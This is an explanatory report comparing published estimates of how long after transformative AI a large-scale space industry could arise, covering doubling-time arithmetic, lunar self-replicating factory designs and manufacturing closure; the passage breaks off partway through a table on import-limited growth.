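# How Long After Transformative AI Until Large-Scale Space Industry: The Published Estimates Compared

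## What the estimates measure and how the growth arithmetic works

In-system space industry is mining, manufacturing and energy collection in the solar system beyond Earth, using material found there. Published estimates of how long after the arrival of advanced AI such an industry could reach a large scale range from weeks to centuries. They differ partly because researchers disagree about machines, physics and economics, and partly because they measure the time from different starting events to different achievements.

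One of the fastest estimates comes from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whom the research institute Epoch AI quotes in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Cotra expects a vast population of superhuman AI agents to start inventing technology faster than people can, and to have things like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology "a year or two" later. Her estimate covers invention, but not how long it would take to build anything in quantity. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) gives one of the slowest estimates. It projects a space economy that grows 3.5% a year, about the rate at which iron use has grown since the Industrial Revolution began. At that rate, people would be exploiting one-eighth of the solar system's resources after 400 years. The projection extends a historical growth rate and does not include AI.

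### Three starting events

Transformative AI is the most loosely defined of the starting points that the estimates use. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed test, which an AI system can pass in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages. Or it could be part of an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that is the main driver of such a transition. Karnofsky conceded that this still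 leaves a lot to judgement, and *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which compares four definitions of the term, calls all of them somewhat ambiguous.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that most people who encountered the definition thought it meant a far smaller change than it does, on the scale of the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they shifted much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

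Defining transformative AI by its consequences also makes its arrival hard to date. Muehlhauser notes that by the time it exists, its effects may only be more or less "locked in", with the growth still to come. An estimate that counts from the first capable system therefore includes the years in which people and machines build robots and factories on Earth, while one that counts from an already transformed economy leaves those years out.

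Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost. The cost condition appears in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), an economic analysis of what follows AGI. The condition matters because few factories would use a system that did an engineer's job at fifty times the salary. Binder wrote in August 2026 that current systems are not close to meeting this standard.

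Superintelligence is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. This definition is slightly stricter than the one Karnofsky quotes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be a less restrictive term than either AGI or superintelligence. A system that greatly sped up a few important sciences but was poor at everything else could be transformative without being either.

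Many years may separate these events, as they do in the scenario *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI that improves AI). There, an industry of robots and AGIs first matches human industry's capacity to support new computing hardware in 2034 to 2039. The discoveries that open the way to superintelligence follow, probably in 2040 to 2045 and by 2050 at the latest. Suppose that in such a world a self-enlarging factory began work on the Moon in 2048, an event the scenario does not include. The wait would be at least nine years counted from AGI, but only three to eight counted from the likelier dates for superintelligence.

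Adding back the missing years between AGI and superintelligence makes the estimates only partly comparable. Robot-run industry on Earth keeps growing during those years, so far more factories and rockets exist if superintelligence arrives late than if it arrives early. "Two years after superintelligence" can therefore describe quite different amounts of work, depending on how much has already been built.

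Some estimates do not count from an AI event. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out how humanity might launch probes to other galaxies, and treats AI and self-replicating machines as things people will plausibly have "over the next few millennia". Its construction times are counted from the start of construction. To use them as estimates of the wait after AI, readers have to add their own estimate of the years between AI and the start of construction.

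To avoid this vagueness, Epoch AI proposes that forecasters define one technology concretely, then state how many AI workers there are, how fast they run and what physical machines they control, and only then work out a time. It could name only one public example, a study by Binder of energy production after AGI.

### Three milestones

Most of the estimates stop at or near one of three achievements, and they are far apart in size.

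Milestone A is the first factory in space that expands itself mostly from local material. It can be small. Unlike a space station or a mining robot, it makes additional machinery for itself. It can still import some parts and supplies. The share of its own parts and supplies that a factory can make from local material is called its manufacturing closure, and few designers expect this to reach 100% at the start.

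Milestone B is about a billion tonnes of equipment in space, a round figure that roughly matches the scale of heavy industry on Earth. For comparison, the world produces nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year.

Milestone C is a set of collectors that captures a large share of the Sun's output. The usual proposal is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate solar collectors orbiting the Sun. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) say that humanity's energy production equals roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that Earth receives "around two-billionths" of the Sun's output. The second figure looks like a slip for one two-billionth, since the size of Earth's disc and its distance from the Sun give about one part in 2.2 billion. On the corrected figure, collectors that caught a tenth of the Sun's light would supply about two trillion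 times as much energy as people now use.

The wording of a milestone can matter as much as its size. In *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, will_aldred (2024) asked whether construction would have begun. In November 2025, the 46 forecasters gave this a 0.3% chance. Milestone C requires the swarm to be largely finished, so a forecaster should give it a lower probability by the same date.

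### The growth formula

Nearly all the faster estimates share one idea. Nobody launches a billion tonnes of machinery from Earth. People launch a seed factory, the first equipment from which a larger industry is to grow, and the machines there build more machines. If the stock doubles at regular intervals, two lines of arithmetic give the time to any later size:

total time = delay until the seed factory works + (number of doublings × doubling time)

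number of doublings = log₂ (final mass ÷ seed mass)

The base-2 logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the first mass to the second. If the seed is 1,000 tonnes, more than twice the mass of the International Space Station, and the goal is milestone B, the final mass is a million times the seed mass. Log₂ of a million is 19.9, so the stock has to double about 20 times. This takes about 20 years if the doubling time is one year, or about 20 months if it is one month. The delay is added in both cases.

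Where an author gives a yearly growth rate g, the doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g). Growth of 3.5% a year means a doubling every 20 years, and growth of 100% a year means one every year. The 400 years in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* are therefore also 20 doublings, though the paper's endpoint differs from milestone B and the equal count is a coincidence. Twenty doublings can take four centuries or less than two years, depending on the doubling time.

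The number of doublings needed to reach milestone C depends on the total mass of the collectors. For illustration, if they orbit at Mercury's distance from the Sun, have a mass of one kilogram per square metre and catch a tenth of the sunlight, their total mass would be about 4 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, four billion times that of milestone B. Reaching it would take 32 doublings from milestone B, or 52 from the original seed. Collectors a hundred times lighter would reduce either count by fewer than seven.

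| Doubling time | 1,000 tonnes to milestone B (20 doublings) | 1,000 tonnes to milestone C (52 doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 20 weeks | 1 year |
| One month | 1.7 years | 4.3 years |
| One year | 20 years | 52 years |
| Five years | 100 years | 260 years |
| Twenty years | 400 years | 1,040 years |

The times in the table exclude the delay and are calculated with a constant doubling time. They increase about a thousandfold from the top row to the bottom, but only 2.6-fold from milestone B to milestone C. The mass of the seed has an even smaller effect. A seed ten times heavier saves 3.3 doublings, which is about 17 years if each doubling takes five years and about three weeks if each takes a week. An error in the doubling time, by contrast, affects every doubling.

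The faster the stock doubles, the larger the share of the total time taken up by the delay before growth begins. The delay runs from the starting event to a working seed, and includes design, testing, launch, the flight, and repairs to whatever fails on arrival. It ends roughly at milestone A. If the delay lasts ten years and the stock then doubles every month, milestone B comes after 11.7 years, of which growth takes about 20 months. Doubling every two months instead would add another 20 months, while a different estimate of the delay could change the total by a decade.

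Real doubling times would not stay constant. Binder models an automated economy on Earth whose output, once the robots and factories exist, could double roughly every year. The build-out before that is slower: electricity generation takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. If a space industry followed that schedule for its first two doublings and then doubled yearly, 20 doublings would take 24 years instead of 20. (Binder does not model space, and a seed factory on the Moon would lack the suppliers that an economy on Earth starts with.)

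Growth could also speed up. Forecasters use the term "industrial explosion" for fast, possibly accelerating growth of physical production once robots build the factories that build robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that at current rates of making factories and robots, output could double every few years or even months, and that growth in living things suggests peak doubling times of days or weeks. If the first doubling took four years and each later one took half as long as the one before, the total time would be 4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + ... years, which stays below eight years however many doublings are added. No physical process can keep accelerating like this, because transport, heat and the speed of the machinery limit how short the doubling time can get. The estimates that reach milestone C within a few years need either a very short doubling time from the outset or substantial acceleration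 before growth reaches that limit.

Steady doubling also means that most of the growth comes late. Half of the final mass is added in the last doubling. Ten doublings before milestone B, the industry weighs about a million tonnes, a thousandth of its eventual size. *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* proposes one-eighth as the limit on development for this reason, since only three doublings then remain before everything is in use, or 60 years at 3.5% growth. With a one-year doubling time, the same limit would give three years' warning.

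The formula depends on several assumptions. The doubling time must account for breakdowns, because new machines that only replace worn-out ones don't add capacity. The supply of ore and power must grow as fast as the machinery. Shipments from Earth must never limit growth, as they will if the factories cannot make some essential part themselves.

### Where space industry stands in late 2026

Space agencies have brought material back from asteroids only as scientific samples. Japan's Hayabusa2 returned about 5 grams from the asteroid Ryugu in 2020, and NASA's OSIRIS-REx returned about 120 grams from Bennu in 2023. The closest anyone has come to manufacturing from local material is a NASA experiment on the Perseverance rover, which made about 120 grams of oxygen from the Martian atmosphere between 2021 and 2023. Companies such as AstroForge and Karman+ have raised tens of millions of dollars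 to mine asteroids, but no one yet extracts material commercially beyond Earth or runs a factory there on local material.

This means that the formula's starting stock of self-enlarging machinery in space is zero, so doubling cannbegin until a first working seed is in place. The whole delay before that point is still ahead. Many of the engineering studies start with a working seed, so their estimates don't measure how long that delay will be.

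### Kinds of evidence

The estimates come from different kinds of work. Engineers have designed factories that would copy themselves on the Moon, physicists have calculated how fast machines could take a planet apart, and economists have modelled robots that build robots. Other estimates are based on the growth of living things, the costs of space projects, the record of past forecasts, or the judgement of forecasters and scenario writers. Epoch AI considers the biological analogies weak evidence on their own, because they show that some physical things can double quickly (fruit fly populations can do so in days) but not whether factories could. It also warns that GDP growth can be a poor guide to when any particular technology will arrive.

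Much of the engineering and physics is exploratory engineering, which works out what known physics permits without claiming that anyone can build it yet. Armstrong and Sandberg, who rely on this method, write that showing a device is compatible with physics is the easy part, and that estimating "when, how and if" anyone could build it is much harder.

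## Engineering designs for factories that build factories on the Moon

A few engineers have designed self-expanding lunar factories in enough detail to specify the mass of the initial equipment, or "seed", and how fast it would grow. Their timelines start from the landing of working equipment, not from the arrival of transformative AI, so they give doubling times but not the delay between the two events. Some of the doubling times are also assumptions, because the designers chose a replication time first and then worked out what machines it would require.

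### NASA's 100-tonne seed

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, edited by Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), reports the results of a ten-week summer study that NASA ran at the University of Santa Clara in 1980. One team designed a lunar factory that would build more of itself from local soil. To find out whether this was feasible as engineering, the team listed the functions the factory must perform, sketched machines for each, and added up their mass and power.

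The seed has a mass of 100 tonnes, very roughly what four Apollo missions could have landed. Once it is on the Moon, mining robots level the ground, and five paving robots melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. Other robots put up a roof of solar cells and, beneath it, three kinds of industrial plant. One uses acid to extract elements from lunar soil, another casts and cuts parts, and the third assembles the parts into machines. Setup takes a working year and produces a disc 120 metres across. The factory then grows outward, using soil that robots strip-mine from a ring around it.

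The team assumed a trial value of one year for this seed to build its own mass, rather than calculating the time. It then estimated that making 100 tonnes of the seed's own components in a year would take 63 to 146 tonnes of machinery, drawing 0.5 to 11.5 megawatts. Since 100 tonnes falls within that range, the team regarded the design as tentatively feasible. A total of several thousand tonnes would have ruled out the one-year figure. The check was still loose, because the range, taken literally, implies that the seed would need between about 8 and 18 working months to copy itself.

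The team's growth table allows two calendar years for each working year, presumably because a solar-powered factory is in darkness for about half of every lunar month. The doubling time is therefore two calendar years.

According to the team, output could reach about a million tonnes a year after 10 working years (20 calendar years) and about four billion after 18 (36 calendar years), roughly what all human industry produced at the time. Output also depends on how the factories cooperate. If each factory builds only its own copy, the number of factories doubles every working year, and output after 18 working years is only 13 million tonnes a year. If every machine helps with whichever copy comes next, new machines start work sooner. The second factory takes half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. The stock of factories then grows about 2.7-fold each working year instead of twofold,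 and output after 18 working years is 280 times higher than without cooperation.

The same formulas give about 33 calendar years with cooperation, and 48 without it, to reach milestone B, a billion tonnes of equipment. Ten million seed-sized factories would cover only about 0.3% of the Moon's surface, but access to free ground could still limit growth. Two members of the study, Taneja and Walsh, argued that identical factories packed on a plane can grow exponentially for only as many generations as each factory has sides, which is six for hexagons. After that, the inner factories have no free ground next to them, and the number of factories grows only with the square of the elapsed time. The team replied that transport corridors or a changed layout could keep the interior supplied. Neither of the team's growth formulas accounts for that transport.

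The team designed for full autonomy, partly because this was the harder case, but accepted that people on Earth could run the factory remotely instead. It called its component figures "only crude estimates" and wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown. A second design in the same chapter, in which whole factories build complete copies of themselves, relies on a solar power station producing tens of gigawatts, thousands of times what the 100-tonne seed uses. The two designs differ in size and output, but the gap gives some idea of how little was settled.

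### An interstellar probe and a desert colony

Shortly before the NASA study, Freitas (1980), in *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe*, designed a replicator that grows about 26 times more slowly. It travels to another star and lands a 443-tonne seed on a moon of a giant planet. Over 500 years the seed grows into a factory of 346,000 tonnes, and over the next 500 the factory builds one new probe, which has a mass of 10.7 million tonnes when fully fuelled. The whole system has to run without human help. Freitas wanted to show that such a mission was plausible, and based the masses on an earlier starship design and on the performance of industrial plants on Earth.

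The growth phase contains 9.6 doublings, so each takes about 52 years. Fuel makes up 94% of the new probe's mass, and balloon-borne factories must extract it from the giant planet's atmosphere. Freitas fixed the 500 years first and then calculated that about 21 balloons, replaced as they wore out, would gather the fuel in time. A larger fleet could have gathered it sooner, so fuel collection does not explain the slow schedule. Freitas also calculated that a seed that did not grow would need 390,000 years to build the probe directly.

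Wear is a bigger problem for a factory that grows slowly. The seed grows by 1.3% a year, and Freitas allowed less than 0.1% a year for spare parts and repair shops, a rate taken from the starship design. But he also gave 30 years as the usual maximum working life of an industrial factory. If machines had to be replaced every 30 years, replacements would use up 3.3% of the stock annually, and the seed would shrink. A factory that doubles every year or two could easily tolerate this much wear.

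A 1995 proposal by Klaus Lackner and Christopher Wendt for a colony of small robots in a desert on Earth is at the fast end of the range. As Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe it in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, robots 10 to 30 centimetres long would scrape up topsoil and carry it to electric ovens, which would separate the ten most common elements at temperatures of up to 2,300°C. Other robots would turn the products into solar panels, track and more robots, and the population would double every three to six months. Lackner and Wendt intended the finished colony to supply energy or fresh water, or to control greenhouse gases, largely without human labour.

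Discover's *robot build thyself*, a magazine account of the proposal, describes a colony that doubles every six months and grows from the size of a football field to the size of a continent in ten years. But ten years at that rate is only 20 doublings, which would expand a football field to about the size of Delaware. Reaching the size of a continent takes about 31 doublings, which is more than 15 years at six months each or just under eight years at three months each. Freitas and Merkle point out that Lackner and Wendt did not specify what the robots are made of or discuss a plant for making their chips, and that hydrogen could easily leak from the ovens. The ovens also rely on carbon to strip oxygen from the minerals. Ordinary lunar soil contains only about 100 parts per million of carbon, so a lunar version would have to recycle it carefully or get more from polar ice.

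*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* includes a chart that places all three designs near a line on which replication time rises with the fourth root of mass, as generation times roughly do among living things. The chart is weak support for the replication times, because Freitas and the NASA team both chose theirs and their two designs fit the rule poorly. The probe's seed is 4.4 times as heavy as the lunar one, so under the rule it should take about 1.5 times as long to replicate, but it takes 50 times as long.

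### A seed that starts too small to copy itself

In *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2013), Metzger, Muscatello and two colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center proposed landing a smaller set of equipment that cannot reproduce itself, to avoid launching a complete replicator. This equipment would make cruder machines, which would make better ones, until lunar industry no longer needed anything from Earth. They compared this to starting with the machinery of the 1700s and catching up with the present within a few decades, which is possible because engineers on Earth already know how to build what comes next.

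The first set has a mass of 7.7 tonnes and contains five excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine that makes solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. It takes in 20 kilograms of soil an hour and produces 4 kilograms of parts. The alloys are poor at first, so second-generation machines have to be 2.5 times as heavy as the originals to do the same work. Third-generation machines have to be 1.5 times as heavy, and fourth-generation machines can be as light as the originals.

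Earth supplies whatever the Moon cannot yet make. The first generation of equipment arrives complete, the second needs ready-made electronics, and the third needs only chips and a few other parts that are hard to make. The fourth builds the machines that print computer chips, the fifth makes chips with them, and the sixth makes everything locally. The fifth also sets aside material for six spacecraft, which carry 72 tonnes of equipment to start a second industry in the asteroid belt.

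Control passes from people to machines over the same period. Operators on Earth run the early robots remotely. Signals take about 2.5 seconds to reach the Moon and return, so each operator works in a simulation, and the robot copies the movements a moment later. Experiments with autonomy begin in the third generation. The robots work under close supervision in the fourth, under loose supervision in the fifth and almost alone in the sixth. Metzger and colleagues needed this shift because the number of operators would otherwise grow with the industry, and because remote control does not work across the much longer delays to the asteroid belt. They based the level of autonomy on a forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected robots that learn from simple rewards and penalties by 2030. They thought this level of autonomy would be enough to complete the lunar phase.

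The paper uses a spreadsheet to balance mass, energy and production time from one generation to the next. In its two main results, landing 12 tonnes leads to an industry with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, while landing 41 tonnes leads to 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 robots. According to the paper's summary, the whole process would take about 20 years.

The two results differ in one setting, how much of the time the factory produces. In the larger case, each printer makes half a kilogram an hour whenever there is power. In the smaller case, the factory pauses production half of the time, which leaves room for experiments or for slow robots to catch up with assembly. This cuts the final mass about 250-fold. Halving the output in each of six steps accounts for a factor of 64, because the losses compound. The rest probably comes from equipment that the factory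 has to build however little else it makes. The third generation, for example, has to build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which takes a larger share of a smaller output.

Other settings also have large effects:

- **Sunlight.** The main runs assume power for 70% of the time, which is possible on a few high points near the poles. At 40%, a more typical figure for sites nearer the equator, growth falls by more than a factor of ten.
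- **Printer speed.** Commercial printers of the time made 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms an hour. At that speed each generation could take as long as 10 years. The authors proposed printing moulds and casting most parts, which they thought could raise the rate to 1 kilogram an hour.
- **Robot speed.** If the robots take three times as long to assemble each machine, the mass to be launched rises from 41 to 83 tonnes, or else the programme takes six to eight years longer. If they are three times faster, about 12 tonnes is enough.

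Rough doubling times follow from the start and end masses, on the assumption that all the equipment was there from the beginning. Growth from 12 to 156 tonnes in 20 years is 3.7 doublings of about 5.4 years each. Growth from 41 to 40,000 tonnes is 9.9 doublings of about 2 years each. (Combining the 12 tonnes with the 40,000 would give 1.7 years, but these figures belong to different runs.)

The growth behind these averages is uneven. Equipment arrives in stages, the model retires most machines after each generation, and in the smaller case the total mass stays near 100 tonnes for years before rising quickly. The 20-year figure is also uncertain. The main runs space the generations two years apart, so the first and last are about 12 years apart and the doubling times fall to roughly 3.2 and 1.2 years.

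Metzger and colleagues assume that after the sixth generation, energy use triples every year, or doubles about every seven and a half months. At that rate, 40,000 tonnes would grow to a billion tonnes in about 9 more years. If each doubling still took two years, it would take about 29. The paper does not model this later growth or the transport between asteroids that it would depend on.

| Design | Starting mass | Doubling time | Source of the time |
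|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas, interstellar probe | 443 tonnes | 52 years | Follows from a chosen 500-year growth phase |
| Metzger and colleagues, reduced production | 12 tonnes | about 5.4 years | Average over 20 years of a modelled process |
| Metzger and colleagues, full production | 41 tonnes | about 2 years | Average over 20 years of a modelled process |
| Freitas and Gilbreath, lunar seed | 100 tonnes | 2 calendar years | Assumed, then checked against machine masses |
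| Lackner and Wendt, desert robots | small robots, about 20 kg each | 3 to 6 months | Designers' figure, for a site on Earth |

Metzger and colleagues described their assessment as very rough and meant it to start a discussion. They left out the costs of developing the technology and paying the remote operators.

### What advanced AI would change

None of these designers considered AI that could do all the engineering and control from the first day, but their figures still show roughly which delays such AI would remove.

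The clearest saving from AGI would be in operating the robots. In the model by Metzger and colleagues, people control the early generations remotely, with a time lag, and the robots become more autonomous in steps. AGI that could control robots well would replace the remote operators and speed up assembly. Judging by the model's runs with different robot speeds, tripling the speed would reduce the launched mass by about 29 tonnes, but the printers would be no faster.

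AI could also shorten the design work, which is part of the delay before landing. The NASA team described this work as a loop in which engineers find a part that the factory cannot make and add a machine to make it, but the new machine then has parts that the factory cannot make. Large numbers of AI engineers could work through these loops much faster than people. No study here estimates the time saved, and some of the loops would end in a test on real hardware, which software cannot speed up as easily.

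Chemistry and energy impose other limits. In NASA's mass and power table, the plant that extracts elements from soil uses about 80% of the power in the low estimate and 96% in the high one. The central computer uses 37 kilowatts and has a mass of 2.2 tonnes. Better software would not reduce most of the energy demand, because that energy goes into breaking down minerals. The extraction plant also accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between the low and high estimates of the seed's total mass, and nearly all of the difference in its power. Whether a 100-tonne seed could copy itself in a year therefore depends heavily on how much machinery the chemistry needs.

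Machine throughput sets a similar limit in the later model. The first set of equipment makes 4 kilograms of parts an hour and has power 70% of the time, so it needs about four months to produce its own mass of 7.7 tonnes. If the parts are 2.5 times as heavy, it needs more than nine months. Both times assume perfect control and instant assembly. Adding printers would help only if the refinery grew too, because the refinery and the plastics plant together produce barely more than 4 kilograms an hour. To double in a week, the fastest rate in the previous section's growth table, this kind of equipment would have to process more than ten times as much material per hour relative to its mass.

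AI might invent such equipment. Capable AI engineers would work on faster casting, better alloys and less wasteful chemistry, and nothing in these studies rules out large improvements. But a forecaster who expects doubling times of weeks is relying on machines that these studies do not describe. With the designs in these studies, very good AI makes doubling times of several months to a few years more believable, but does little to shorten them further.

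Even this rests on paper calculations. A design study can show that there is no obvious physical obstacle, because the elements are in the soil, the Sun supplies enough power, and rockets could land the total mass of the machines, but it cannot show that the parts work together. The mass estimate for each machine assumes that the others perform as planned. In a real factory, abrasive dust from the excavators gets into the bearings, impure metal from the refinery cracks in the casting machine, and a breakdown in one plant leaves the others idle.

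The NASA team proposed testing self-replication on Earth in four stages. In the first, a robot would assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. In the second, the robot would also have to make other useful products. In the third, it would receive only metal bars and sheets, and in the fourth, only minerals, ores and soil. The team expected the fourth stage to be the hardest because the system would have to produce every alloy and chemical its machines required.

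## How much of a factory must be made in space

The growth formula holds only while shipments from Earth don't limit growth. If a lunar factory can make 95% of its own mass, each new tonne of machinery still contains 50 kilograms of parts from Earth. A 100-tonne factory would need only five tonnes of these parts, but a billion tonnes of equipment would need 50 million tonnes. Estimates in which the stock of equipment keeps doubling every few months or years therefore depend on manufacturing closure very close to 100%, or on deliveries from Earth that grow almost as fast as the industry in space. Forecasters who expect neither will estimate much longer times, even if they assume the same machines.

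### How to measure closure

Freitas and Gilbreath distinguish closure of matter, energy and information. A factory with matter closure can extract and shape all the material it is made of. With energy closure, it can generate enough power for all its processes, including making more power equipment. With information closure, it can control those processes without outside help, so a factory that people operate remotely from Earth has only partial information closure. AI that could run the whole factory would make it complete.

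Most lunar designs get their energy from solar cells made from local silicon. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) instead proposes nuclear reactors built from lunar resources, because they would keep working through the lunar night. But average soil from the Moon's dark plains contains about 0.8 parts per million of uranium, so producing a tonne of uranium would require more than a million tonnes of soil unless prospectors found richer deposits.

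Designers can measure matter closure by mass or by the number of kinds of part, and the results can differ widely. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the 1980 NASA study, assumes that a typical part weighs 0.1 kilograms and that the factory contains about a thousand of each kind. The 100-tonne seed then has about a million parts of a thousand kinds. If it could not make 100 of those kinds, and those parts weighed a tenth as much as the average, closure would be 90% by kind but 99% by mass. Closure by mass determines how much mass has to come from Earth, but closure by kind better indicates how easily production could stop, because a machine that lacks one small part may not work at all.

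The factory must also make its parts fast enough. According to the appendix, a casting robot would have to shape a mould about every 30 seconds to produce a million parts in a year.

A settlement can also make most of a product locally and still import a lot, as an example in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) shows. Over ten years, the settlement's factory makes 850 tonnes of a product and another 150 tonnes arrive finished from Earth, so 85% of the product is local. But the factory also needs 85 tonnes of imported process materials and 61 tonnes of other support, and the plant itself has a mass of 123 tonnes. Imports total 419 tonnes, 58% less than the 1,000 tonnes needed if all of the product came from Earth. Even without the plant, which is shipped only once, imports equal about 30% of the product's mass. The paper also notes that a factory can meet all the demand for a component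 while importing the powder used to make it.

### What the lunar designers planned to import

The figure most often quoted from the NASA study, 90 to 96% closure, comes from three 1979 and 1980 studies of manufacturing in space, according to Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the same lunar factory in a conference paper. Those studies covered factories that make other products, not copies of themselves, and the NASA team did not derive the figure for the lunar factory. The missing 4 to 10% consists of "vitamin parts", named after the vitamins that people need but cannot make. The NASA team's examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

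The team's own calculation concerns chemical elements. For each element, it worked out how much lunar soil the factory must process:

soil per kilogram of product = element's share of the product ÷ (its share of the soil × the fraction recovered)

The team assumed that the chemical plant recovers 93% of every element. If wiring made up 1% of a machine's mass, copper wire would require about 750 kilograms of soil per kilogram of machine, while aluminium wire would require 0.16 kilograms. The same batch of soil can supply many elements, so the total amount of soil needed depends on the element that is scarcest relative to need.

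By this method, a factory that uses only 18 elements, as the team estimated for its own design, needs 45 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product to reach full closure. A factory that uses the mix of 84 elements American industry consumed in the 1970s needs 2,984 kilograms. To copy a 100-tonne seed, the robots would have to mine 4,500 tonnes of soil in the first case and about 300,000 tonnes in the second. In either case, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product is enough for more than 90% closure, and the team concluded it may be cheaper to stop at 90 to 95% and import the rest. The calculation shows that the elements are available, but not that the factory could turn them into working chips or bearings.

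Metzger and colleagues aimed to reach full closure in stages. Their targets are to make 90% of the lunar industry's electronics on the Moon in the third generation of equipment, 95% in the fourth, 99% in the fifth and 100% in the sixth. Lunar factories make the robots' structural parts from the third generation onwards, while cameras, computers, motors and sensors still come from Earth for a time.

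These targets refer to electronics, which are only a small part of the total mass. In the first set of equipment, the listed electronics have a mass of about 390 kilograms out of 7.7 tonnes, or 5%. If later machines had the same proportions, importing all the electronics would mean 95% closure by mass, and the targets for the third, fourth and fifth generations would correspond to about 99.5%, 99.75% and 99.95%. (This conversion leaves out the robots' imported motors and any other parts that the table of masses does not count as electronics.)

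The difference between 99.5% and 100% still matters in their model. When they assumed that the lunar industry made no computer chips, the mass launched from Earth grew exponentially with the industry, and they concluded that chips alone would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. They added that if the industry missed its electronics targets, it could grow more slowly to keep imports affordable.

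A Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Design and Optimization of a Self-Expanding Lunar Factory* (2025), reports lower closure and slower growth. Its simulated factory starts at 8.9 tonnes and can triple its mass in five years, with 85% of new components made from lunar resources. Limits on power and processing keep growth linear. Raising deliveries from 500 to 2,500 kilograms a year increased the growth in mass from 25 to 44 tonnes and the lunar share of components from 58% to 71%. The extra imports probably relieved bottlenecks that had kept local machinery from producing more. If so, cutting imports too early could reduce closure as well as growth.

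### Why the last few per cent are the hardest

The equipment that makes chips is far heavier than the chips themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote the systems engineer George Friedman as saying that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips, and they put the ratio at around 35,000 to one. The NASA appendix allowed 7 tonnes for a microelectronics plant. Today, a single machine that prints the most advanced chips weighs more than 100 tonnes, which is more than the whole NASA seed, and a chip factory needs many other machines.

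Making chips in space also requires dust-free laboratories, and in the model by Metzger and colleagues, the 80 tonnes of construction equipment are for building them. They expected the first lunar chips to hold fewer transistors than chips from Earth, but enough for simple machines. They also planned for one laboratory to supply many sites. A chip plant too large for a 100-tonne factory would be a small part of a million-tonne industry, so closure could rise as the industry grows.

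Bearings are difficult to make because they must be very precise. The NASA appendix gives an accuracy of about a tenth of a millimetre for small plaster castings, but the balls in a good bearing must be round to within about a thousandth of a millimetre. The design includes a laser to finish the castings, but precision grinding would need machines that themselves contain good bearings.

Lubricants and reagents depend on elements that are scarce on the Moon. Most oils are mostly carbon and hydrogen, and soil from the dark plains contains even less hydrogen (about 55 parts per million) than carbon. The NASA design casts most of its parts in plaster molds, which need 483 kilograms of water. Extracting the hydrogen for that water from ordinary soil would mean processing about 1,000 tonnes of soil, though polar ice could reduce this. The factory reuses the plaster every day, so after the first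 supply it would only need to replace the water that leaked. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* suggests that material from asteroids would allow full physical closure, but that would require transport between asteroids and the Moon.

In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery (2016) holds that complete self-replication requires a factory to make all its own parts and every tool needed to make them. According to Freitas and Gilbreath, the list of required parts is finite if making each part adds, on average, less than one new part to the list. With an average of 0.5, a list of 1,000 kinds of part would grow to 2,000. With 0.9 it would grow to 10,000, and with 1 or more it would never end. A complete parts list would help to determine whether the requirements are finite, but the NASA appendix estimates that compiling one would take tens of thousands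 of working hours even for the simplest system, and the team did not attempt it.

### Growth when imports are limited

A simple model shows how closure affects the timeline. Let M be the existing mass of equipment in space, k its yearly growth rate when nothing is in short supply, c the share of each new tonne that the industry makes locally, and I the number of tonnes that Earth can supply each year. Then:

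yearly growth = the smaller of k × M and I ÷ (1 − c)

Growth is exponential until M exceeds I ÷ (k × (1 − c)). After that, imports run short, and the industry adds the same number of tonnes every year.

Suppose that Earth supplies a fixed 10,000 tonnes a year, enough to land a hundred NASA seeds. Metzger and colleagues assume that landing one kilogram near the lunar poles requires launching about four kilograms into low Earth orbit, so rockets would have to launch about 40,000 tonnes a year. At 95% closure, the industry could add at most 200,000 tonnes a year and would take about 5,000 years to add a billion tonnes. At 99.9% closure, it could add up to 10 million tonnes a year, which would cut the time to about 100 years.

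Faster machines would barely shorten the 5,000 years. If a 1,000-tonne seed doubled every year at 95% closure, imports would run short after about eight years. If it doubled every week, they would run short within a month, with nearly all of the 5,000 years remaining.

The table gives the total time for a 1,000-tonne seed to grow to a billion tonnes if its mass doubles every year until imports run short. In the last column, the supply of imports starts at 10,000 tonnes a year and grows by 25% annually.

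| Closure by mass | Most growth per year, fixed supply | Time with fixed supply | Time with growing supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 tonnes | about 10,000 years | 35 years |
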